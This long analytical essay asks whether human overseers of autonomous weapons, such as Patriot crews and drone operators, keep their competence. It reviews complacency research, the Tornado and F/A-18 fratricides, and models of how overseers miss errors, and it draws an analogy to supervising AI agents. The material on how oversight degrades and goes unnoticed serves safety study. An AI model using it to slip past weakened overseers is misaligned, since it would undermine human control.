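# Do overseers of advanced AI keep their competence? The evidence from supervising lethal autonomous systems

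## What does an overseer of autonomous weapons do, and what does staying competent mean?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its overseer is the person who monitors it and can stop or correct it. Armed forces have given people this role since the 1980s, mainly in air defence, where missiles approach too fast for a crew to work out every shot by hand.

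A radar has picked up an object, software has classified it as a hostile missile, and the launcher will fire unless the operator stops it. The operator's screen shows a symbol with a speed, a height and a label. If the label is right, stopping the launch may kill the people the battery protects, but allowing it may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft if the label is wrong. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write that an operator has about 15 seconds to veto a launch in the automatic mode of Patriot, an American missile system. They consider that too short to identify false targets or resolve doubts about whether a target is friend or foe.

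On most days the software is right and the operator has nothing to do. After months of agreeing with the software, the operator may not notice when it is wrong. The same concern applies outside the armed forces, where companies now deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal through many steps with limited human input. A common safeguard there is also a person who watches the system and can stop it.

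### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the overseer's position relative to a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. Patriot can run with its operator either in the loop or on it, and Cummings and colleagues call these modes management by consent and management by exception. The practical difference is that when a distracted or confused operator does nothing, the system holds fire under management by consent but can fire under management by exception.

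The engineer Thomas Sheridan drew up a finer scale with ten levels, and *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) adapted it for US Army readers. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists possible actions, at level 3 it narrows the list, and at level 4 it suggests a single action. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action, as with the operator who has 15 seconds. From level 7 upwards it acts first and informs the operator afterwards, or only on request, or not at all.

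Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that the loop terms are not universally agreed legal categories, and that how much control an operator really has depends on the system's design, its deployment and whether the operator can still intervene. An operator can go from in the loop to on the loop to out of it during a single drone flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv in which a pilot steered a drone towards a car, selected it as the target and waited for a red flash that showed the onboard computer had locked on. Then he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The pilot was in the loop when he chose the target. After that he was at best on the loop, and only for as long as he could still steer the drone away. At the front, where jamming often cuts the radio link, he would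 soon have been out of the loop.

Even then the drone would not have been an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because a person had picked the car. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reserves the term for weapons that select a target and apply force to it without human intervention, so the user does not choose the specific target and may not even know what it is. The US military's Directive 3000.09 uses almost the same wording. A weapon can meet this definition even if a person is watching and can veto its fire, as with an air-defence missile in automatic mode, which needs no further human action to fire. Despite the similar wording, Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons"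 means.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve. Journalists say the Israeli systems Lavender and The Gospel do this, though the Israeli army disputes their account of Lavender. Someone who approves proposals has to make a judgement before anything happens, while someone who watches an autonomous weapon has to interrupt a process that is already running. A person could be good at one of these jobs and bad at the other.

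### Supervisory control

Both jobs are forms of supervisory control, in which a computer runs the task and a human supervisor reads its feedback and gives it commands only from time to time.

Air defence changed in this direction over several decades. In the history that Hawley and colleagues give, gun crews found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. Missiles were too expensive to use that way, so from the 1950s somebody had to choose which unit would fire one or two of them at which threat. Computers then took over parts of that choice. An American command system called Missile Minder recommended which units to use against which threats and could generate the commands for an air battle automatically. Operators went from fighting one threat at a time to managing a pool of resources.

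Hawley and colleagues cite research by Parasuraman and Riley to argue that automation changes the nature of the operator's work, often in ways that designers did not foresee, rather than just making the old work lighter. In 2005, more than twenty years after the US Army began to field Patriot, they also acknowledged that nobody in air defence and many similar fields understood well what the supervisory role consists of or how to prepare trainees for it.

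People can supervise only a limited number of machines, even when they no longer control them manually. In Cummings and Guerlain's simulation of future Tomahawk cruise missiles, operators who supervised 16 missiles performed worse and understood the situation less well than those who supervised 8 or 12, at both slow and fast tempos. Cummings and colleagues call the result narrow but note that studies of air traffic control found a similar drop beyond 16 aircraft.

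### Three abilities, and moral engagement

An overseer's competence consists of three abilities. The first is noticing that something is wrong, for instance that a supposed missile is flying at an airliner's speed. The second is judging whether this justifies overruling a machine that is usually right and may have data the operator lacks. The third is intervening in time and without making matters worse. This can involve finding the right control, holding fire on one track while the rest of the defence continues, or taking over manually if necessary.

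A person can have some of these abilities and lack the others. In Cummings and colleagues' account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators could hardly miss that something was wrong, because hundreds of alarms and warnings reached them in a very short time. But they misjudged the problem, settling on several wrong explanations and ignoring information that did not fit, so their interventions made it worse. It would be unfair to blame the whole failure on a lack of skill, because the plant had no instrument that showed the level of coolant in the core and no indicator that a relief valve had stuck open. Competence depends partly on what the display shows and how much time there is, and any study of overseers has to separate those things from what the person can do.

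Moral engagement is separate from skill. It means seeing what is at stake for those affected, treating the decision as one's own, and being willing to refuse. Imagine two operators who each face a friendly aircraft that has been mislabeled as a threat. One reads the track correctly and knows how to stop the launch, but he regards the engagement as the machine's responsibility, expects no blame, and lets it proceed. The other would refuse any order to fire on a friendly crew, but she cannot read the display well enough to see that there is a crew. The aircraft is shot down in both cases, but a skills test would reveal only her failing, and more simulator training would help only her.

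### Deskilling, reskilling and upskilling

Deskilling is losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine now does the work that used to teach it. Reskilling is gaining a different ability that the new role requires. Upskilling is getting better at an ability the role already used. All three can happen in the same crew. For example, veterans may forget how to classify tracks by hand, and recruits may never learn how. The whole crew may learn when to hand control to the computer and when to take it back, while the officer who always allocated the missiles may get better at doing so.

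A lost skill matters if the overseer still needs it when the machine is wrong. Few people would want today's missile crews to find aircraft by ear, so losing that skill doesn't matter. The difficulty is that some of the skills overseers still need grew out of the manual work. Cummings and colleagues list the decay of manual and mental skills among the problems of too much automation, along with the time and difficulty of diagnosing a failure and taking over.

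Hawley and colleagues divide the problems of supervisory control into skill decay and loss of situational awareness. They follow the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley in defining situational awareness as perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and projecting what it will do next. An operator can lose situational awareness during a dull hour and regain it after a short break, so such a lapse is weak evidence of deskilling. A single disaster is also weak evidence, because a crew that shoots down the wrong aircraft may have lost a skill, never had it, or had too little time to use it. To show deskilling, a researcher needs to compare operators with themselves at an earlier date, or with similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

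### Why weapons are a useful test

The military's record of supervising automated weapons is unusually long. In both Gulf wars, according to Hawley and colleagues, Patriot crews engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode that they only monitored. These overseers were soldiers trained for the job, so their failures are more informative than those of office workers given new software. Patriot also fired on friendly aircraft, and deaths from friendly fire lead to formal inquiries. Civil aviation has a comparable record of automation and accident investigation, but airline pilots do not have to decide whether to let a machine kill someone.

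The record is biased, though, because inquiries follow disasters, not bad launches that an operator stopped. It may therefore make overseers look worse than they are.

### Autonomous weapons in 2026

By late 2026, weapons that pick their own targets had reached the war in Ukraine, though how widely they are used is unclear. The ordinary AI-guided drone there still works like the one in the test outside Kyiv, where a person chooses the target and software steers the last stretch. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year and that a human decides whether to use the technology, according to Hindustan Times.

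The best-known claim of fuller autonomy concerns a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. *New Scientist* first reported it on 10 June 2026, according to *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's notice of the article. The report rests on what Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of a Ukrainian drone company, said at a press event about a trial some two years earlier. The fullest retelling is *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, from the Ukrainian news site Главком. In that account, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then searched for targets by themselves, in what their makers called "Terminator" mode. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*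 (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Piloted drones went to look afterwards, and he gave the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Much of this remains unconfirmed. No video of the attack exists, so the deaths are inferred from what the piloted drones found later. Another Ukrainian report, Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, makes clear that Kokhanovskyy was not there; he said that a Ukrainian unit had carried out the test. Kyiv has not confirmed the attack and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy said the ban was why the method never spread. Some later commentary omits these cautions. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz,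 2026), for example, presents the deaths of at least two combatants as established fact. The story is plausible given what small drones can now do, but it is a second-hand account from one man who makes such drones.

There is firmer evidence for an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a small Russian drone killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators sent the drone towards a petrol station and that, near the station, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall instead. Investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator, but they found an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer. Ukrainian officials say its code showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. *New York Times* reporters photographed such computers in the wreckage of two drones,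 and Nvidia confirmed what they were.

A minicomputer shows that a drone could have chosen its own target, but the claim that this one did depends on how Ukrainian officials and experts read the code, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the investigation, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. In UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, a Ukrainian presidential adviser says there are dozens of such drones around Zaporizhzhia each day, a figure no one else has confirmed. Ukraine's former defence minister says the country is testing its own self-targeting systems in Crimea. Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests.

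Weapons like these leave the overseer with nothing to do after launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people put in beforehand can matter for liability. The same holds for competence. The people who launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia could use their skill to choose an area, a category of object and a time of day, but they had no chance to notice that it was about to hit a wall with people sheltering nearby. Evidence about whether overseers keep their abilities therefore has to come from weapons and targeting software that still have a person at the screen.

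No treaty yet requires a human to oversee autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, but the experts are to recommend whether the instrument should become one.

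## Why might a more reliable machine make its overseer worse?

Each mistake a machine makes gives its overseer a chance to practise noticing a fault, working out its cause and stepping in. An overseer whose machine rarely errs gets little of this practice and also has good reason to check less often. Overseers can therefore become less competent as the machine becomes more reliable, even if they haven't been lazy.

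Researchers have described several ways this can happen. Overseers may forget skills they no longer use, and their attention may drift from a screen where little happens. They may check too little because checking has never found a problem, or they may notice something odd and dismiss it because errors are so rare. When they have to take over, they may not know what the machine has been doing. The evidence is better for some of these than for others.

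### Lost practice

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about the operators of industrial plants. She argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can. They leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, along with the job of monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

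Taking over from the machine requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when. Experts who have spent a long time only monitoring may therefore control the plant like novices. They may also be unable to tell whether the fault or their own corrections are making the output swing. Because they take over only when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than they did when they ran the plant by hand.

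Taking over also requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People gain this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Operators taught theory in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If so, early experience with an automated system is a poor guide to how well people will supervise it twenty years later. Her "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

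The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and does not measure how fast operators' skills decay in industrial plants. Part of the argument also applies poorly to weapons, because an operator who vetoes a launch does not need fine manual control, though he does need to know how aircraft behave and how the software fails.

Short breaks from manual work seem to do little harm. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 18 young adults perform three tasks at once on a simulated flight display. The participants handed one task to software for ten minutes, then took it back, and repeated this cycle four times. They showed no lasting loss of performance compared with their own earlier results or with six people whose tasks stayed manual. With so few people, the researchers could have missed a small loss, and ten minutes is much shorter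 than the years that worried Bainbridge.

### Declining vigilance

Citing vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concludes that people cannot do the basic job of watching for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log readings is a traditional way to keep them attentive, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

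Researchers have since observed a decline in attention among people who watch for cyber intrusions, run semi-automated trains and monitor industrial processes. A more reliable machine is duller to watch because less goes wrong.

People tend to miss more signals as a watch goes on, but their attention declines gradually rather than failing at the half-hour mark. Rest restores it, so an armed force can deal with much of the problem by shortening shifts.

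### Complacency

Complacency here means checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants, though definitions vary. Singh, Tiwari and Singh define automation-induced complacency as an inability to detect a malfunction, which would include someone who looked carefully and still missed it. The older definition that NASA used to classify aircraft incidents required an unjustified assumption that the system was working. The difference matters because people who rarely check a reliable machine may be making a sensible choice.

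*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported what it described as the first experimental evidence for complacency. In two experiments, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for faults. The software's reliability either stayed constant or alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the faults it missed than people whose software varied.

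In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues reported what appears to be the first of these experiments. Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps to keep fuel tanks at the right level, while software monitored four meters. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from its normal position. If the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to press the right key.

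For half of the constant group, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%), and for the other half it caught 9 (56.25%). For the variable group, it alternated between these two levels. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but in each of the eleven blocks that followed, the variable group detected significantly more of the faults the software missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the software's fault detection, and the constant group improved but did not catch up.

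People detected fewer faults when the software's reliability never changed, but this result does not show that more reliable software makes people complacent. Within the constant group, people whose software caught 87.5% of faults did no worse than people whose software caught 56.25%. In practice, high reliability and constant reliability may be hard to separate, because a machine that is right 999 times in 1,000 has little room to vary. The researchers suggested that complacency could also be a problem at 99% or above, but they did not test software that good.

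The instructions also make it debatable whether missing a fault counts as "complacency". The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the monitoring was automated, but also told them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Someone who missed a fault while steering carefully was still following the instruction to focus on steering.

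Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the software's reliability varied. So participants with other tasks could see the failures but missed them because they were attending to something else. This suggests giving overseers no other tasks, though doing so for a whole shift risks the problem found in Mackworth's studies, which half-hour sessions are too short to rule out. Too little automation also causes difficulties, which Cummings and colleagues say include complacency and boredom.

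### Poor awareness at takeover

An overseer who has kept both skill and attention may still not know enough about the current situation to act well. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions and decisions that would guide their later actions. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system lacks this preparation and must act on minimal information, and a Patriot operator, with only 15 seconds, has no time to acquire it.

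Automatic control can also hide a failure. If a valve starts to leak, the controller may compensate for the lost flow until it no longer can, so the operator sees the problem only once it is large. A better controller can compensate for longer. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, although engineers usually consider gradual failure a virtue.

Soldiers face an extreme version of this. Cummings and colleagues describe military operations as long periods of inactivity followed by short bursts of intense action, when operators have to reorient themselves just as their performance matters most. Hawley and colleagues, following Sheridan, use the term "trading control" for a Patriot operator's switch to automatic mode to engage a ballistic missile. The main difficulty is knowing when to hand over control and when to take it back. An operator who has lost track of the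 air picture is poorly placed to judge when to take it back.

Studies of driving suggest that an overseer's awareness depends heavily on what else they do while the machine works. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, compared cars that only regulate their speed and distance with cars that largely drive themselves. With either system, drivers who did other things, such as using a screen, were less aware of the situation than in manual driving. The important difference was that drivers of highly automated cars could look away, while those using cruise control still had to watch the road. The evidence on partial automation is less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting a marked increase in glances away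 from the road.

An overseer's awareness at the moment of takeover matters more for some kinds of oversight than for others. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish handover, in which a person takes control from a failing system, from error detection, in which a person identifies a bad output and decides whether to override it. They hold that a safe handover requires enough situational awareness. Someone who has an hour to review a list of proposed targets can rebuild that awareness before deciding, but someone watching an autonomous weapon often doesn't have time.

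### Does more automation make failures worse?

Most of the experiments relevant to human takeover varied how much of a task the machine does, not how reliable it is. The two are connected in practice because people tend to hand more of a task to a machine they have found reliable.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 such experiments and found that more automation improved performance while the machine worked but worsened it when the machine failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call the pattern they found the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The findings led to a long dispute, in which some of the original researchers replied to their critics.

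The meta-analysis measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). The degree of automation had an average correlation of +0.51 with routine performance (16 studies), −0.34 with how well people resumed the task after a breakdown (nine studies), and −0.29 with situational awareness (11 studies). The trade-off was strongest in six studies where the added automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In those studies, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although only some of the six measured performance after a breakdown.

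These figures show the direction of the effect but not its size, because the researchers worked from rankings and statistical significance. Most of the studies used students as participants, and several found no effect on how well people performed when the automation failed.

An experiment with simulated weapons fits the pattern. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified the target, and either the pilot or the computer controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled the release.

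The main failure to replicate came from a much more realistic study. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) had expert operators test the pressure relief system in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More support did not make the operators worse at handling a failure, and their awareness of the situation improved on the study's measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

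Wickens and colleagues object that the simulated failure was in the plant rather than in the automation. A valve failed to close while the computer support kept working, and good support might well help operators deal with a broken valve. They also say that the measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what the readings were. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect one. The operators' own ratings of whether automation left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

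The objection about the valve is a good one, and it matters for weapons because the nuclear study did not test cases where the machine itself is wrong, as when a battery's software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile. The ratings are weaker evidence, since people can feel out of the loop and still perform well. Even so, Wickens and colleagues accept that the original meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they say the question is still open.

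More generally, Jamieson and Skraaning think that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that experiments on simple tasks therefore cannot predict how people will perform in a nuclear plant. If they are right, the student experiments are weak evidence about air defence, but results from a nuclear simulator may be weak evidence too.

### Why deference can be rational

Suppose the software has labelled a track as a hostile missile, but the operator notices that it is flying at an airliner's speed, and that such a speed is 20 times more likely when the label is wrong than when it is right. By Bayes' rule, noticing the speed multiplies the odds that the label is wrong by 20, so whether the operator should believe the label still depends on how often the software errs.

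| Machine's error rate | Odds of error before the evidence | Odds after | Chance that the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 20 to 999 | 2% |

If the machine's error rate is 5%, the odd speed means it is about as likely to be wrong as right. If the error rate is 0.1%, there is still a 98% chance that it is right. An operator who lets the launch go ahead in the second case has reasoned correctly, even if the aircraft turns out to be friendly. Investigators may later find that he ignored a clear warning sign, but to judge him fairly they would need to know how often the same sign had appeared on tracks that really were missiles.

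If shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than about 50 times as bad as failing to stop a missile, the operator should hold fire even when there is only a 2% chance that the target is friendly.

Operators should also consider the error rate for cases like the one in front of them, which may be far from the average. If the software is usually excellent but often mislabels aircraft that return along a certain route, an operator who knows this should trust it much less on that route. People learn about such weaknesses by seeing the machine fail. Operators who have lost that knowledge, or never had it, can rely only on the average, so deferring to the machine is rational for them partly because they know less.

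The same logic explains why an overseer may miss more errors as they become rarer. Suppose an overseer gives each of the machine's decisions a suspicion score and objects when the score is above a cut-off. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when the machine is right and on 3 when it is wrong. The two curves overlap, so any cut-off leads to some mistakes. If p is the machine's error rate, the cut-off that leads to the fewest is 3/2 + ln[(1−p)/p]/3.

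At an error rate of 5%, this cut-off is about 2.5 and the overseer catches 70% of the errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, the cut-off rises to about 3.8 and an equally perceptive overseer catches 21%.

In this model, a warning can correct an overseer's excessive deference but can't restore a lost ability to tell good decisions from bad ones. Suppose conditions change and the error rate jumps to 20%. An overseer who hears of this immediately can lower the cut-off and catch 85% of errors, while one who isn't told goes on catching 21%. An overseer who has also lost skill, so that errors now score only 1.5 on average, will catch just 43% even when he knows the new error rate.

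Real people may not behave like this model. In the 1992 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, two groups used software whose reliability stayed constant. The better software missed two faults in each ten-minute block and the worse software missed seven, but the two groups caught similar shares of the missed faults. This is only weak evidence that rarity has no effect on detection, because two faults in ten minutes is still frequent compared with one error in 1,000 decisions.

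### Counting the errors that get through

Let r be the machine's reliability, the share of its decisions that are correct under stated conditions, and let h be the share of its errors that the overseer catches. Then the share of decisions that are wrong and go uncaught is (1−r)(1−h). The table applies this formula to 10,000 decisions, using illustrative values.

| Machine and overseer | Machine errors | Caught | Uncaught |
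|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.95, practised overseer (h = 0.7) | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| r = 0.999, weakened overseer (h = 0.1) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Conditions change, r = 0.8, practised overseer (h = 0.7) | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Conditions change, r = 0.8, weakened overseer (h = 0.1) | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |

In ordinary conditions, the better machine is far safer. Uncaught errors fall from 150 to 9, even though the overseer has become much worse. Removing the overseer would add only one error, bringing the total to 10. Someone who looked only at these figures could reasonably conclude that reliability had made oversight unnecessary.

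But a reliability figure holds only for the conditions in which someone measured it. Cummings and colleagues warn that automated systems can be brittle, meaning they may not cope with novel events or may work badly near the limits of what their designers intended. In war, the enemy has good reason to create such events. If r drops to 0.8, the weakened overseer misses errors in 18% of all decisions, against 6% for the practised one. Even if changed conditions affect only 1 decision in 200, they produce about as many uncaught errors as all the other decisions together.

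The overseer's decline is not a reason to keep the worse machine. If the reliability of both machines falls to 0.8 when conditions change, the better machine with a weakened overseer still makes fewer uncaught errors in total than the worse machine, unless changed conditions affect more than about a tenth of decisions. The best combination is the better machine with a practised overseer, which lets through 3 errors per 10,000 decisions in ordinary conditions and 600 in changed ones. Compared with a weakened overseer, a practised one prevents 6 more errors per 10,000 in ordinary conditions and 1,200 more in changed ones, so almost all the value of practice lies in situations that may not have happened yet.

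The formula may overstate how well the practised overseer performs. It keeps his catch rate at 70% after conditions change, but he learned on familiar errors and the new ones may be harder to spot. Bainbridge observes that nobody can train people on unforeseen faults, so training has to teach general strategies for solving problems. Even in ordinary conditions, h can fall without any change in the overseer, because engineers may remove the obvious errors first and leave him with the difficult ones.

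The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a practised overseer catches 7 of the better machine's 10 errors but also stops 1% of its correct decisions. He then blocks about 100 correct decisions to prevent 7 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong decision does more than about 14 times as much harm as blocking a correct one. An overseer of a very reliable machine therefore has to be good at letting correct decisions stand as well as at stopping wrong ones. Gaube and colleagues also warn that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies.

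An organisation may not notice that its overseers have weakened. If the machine makes ten errors in 10,000 ordinary decisions and the overseer catches one, the organisation sees that one but may never discover the other nine. A low number of catches could mean that the machine is excellent or that the overseer has stopped noticing errors, so the organisation can't work out h from its records unless it plants test errors or investigates every outcome.

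So even a highly reliable machine still needs oversight, but adding a person does not necessarily make it safe. Bainbridge points out that people often automate a decision because a computer can make it faster and weigh more factors. The overseer then cannot check the decision in real time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. She calls this an impossible task if the computer was brought in because human judgement was inadequate, since the overseer has only that same judgement to rely on. More practice would not make the task possible. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she thinks only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she writes, nobody should build the process.

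## What happened to the skills of Patriot and Aegis crews?

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence branch asked the Army Research Laboratory how this had happened. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist there who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the inquiry. Much of the public evidence about Patriot crews' skills comes from him and his colleagues, so it is detailed but depends heavily on one group's judgement.

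### The crew and its two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, which is a van where a crew of three runs the air battle. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes the crew's jobs. The tactical control officer, usually a lieutenant or warrant officer, decides whether to fire. The tactical control assistant, a more junior soldier, helps assess the tracks on the screen, switches the launchers from standby to operate and presses the switch that launches a missile. The third soldier handles communications. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

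The software classifies each object the radar detects, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so they threaten the battery. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, in which the battery fires unless someone stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

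*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to destroy incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more cluttered airspace, where the software is much more likely to misclassify objects. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement.

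Some crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army was impressed with Patriot and kept relying on its automatic mode. It also gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble. He says a member of the Army's investigating team told him 12 years later that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

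### The Tornado

Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The rules allowed a battery to defend itself against such a missile without asking permission. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, and the battery fired. Cummings and colleagues considered even 15 seconds too short.

The wrong label may also have removed a safeguard. Graves and colleagues explain that under some orders crews may fire on an aircraft only after identifying it as hostile, but they engage ballistic and air-to-surface missiles on the software's classification alone. If crews followed the same practice in 2003, they did not have to identify the Tornado as hostile before firing, because the software had classified it as a missile.

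What the crew saw is harder to reconstruct, partly because the Army's inquiry reports are classified. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's work, complained of an apparent "lack of cognizance" of what the displays presented, which suggests there was something on the screen to notice. But Vane had asked Hawley's team to explain how the air-defence branch had got into this situation and did not want the incidents dissected further, so the team's reports contain little about what the crew could have picked out in ten seconds.

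### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any missile was fired. Batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the software could select a target but could not shoot until someone made a launcher ready.

In Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference then created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was running the air battle at the battalion command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The missile was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own seeker for the final approach. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker found the F/A-18.

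Hawley's 2007 report, like several other Army accounts, says that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In the 2017 account, the track on the screen was not the F/A-18, and Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit. The difference matters for judging the crew because, if the software had mislabeled the aircraft, a skilled operator might have noticed that the supposed missile was moving like an aircraft.

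An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because there had been enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and reflected hindsight bias. He is probably right about the abort, but the director had made an earlier mistake. He had either not known or forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and keeping track of a machine's mode is a basic part of supervising it. But the standby arrangement made this an easy mistake, because an order that sounded like a preparation had become an order to fire.

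The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then withdrew their authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the campaign. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

### What the 18% figure means

According to Hawley's 2007 report, 18% of Patriot's engagements in the invasion were fratricide, the military term for killing one's own side. Of the American units' 11 engagements, nine were successful against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed the Tornado and the F/A-18.

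Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the fratricide rate precisely. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a fratricide, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 2% to 52%. Even this wide interval relies on too strong an assumption, because units changed how they operated after the first incident.

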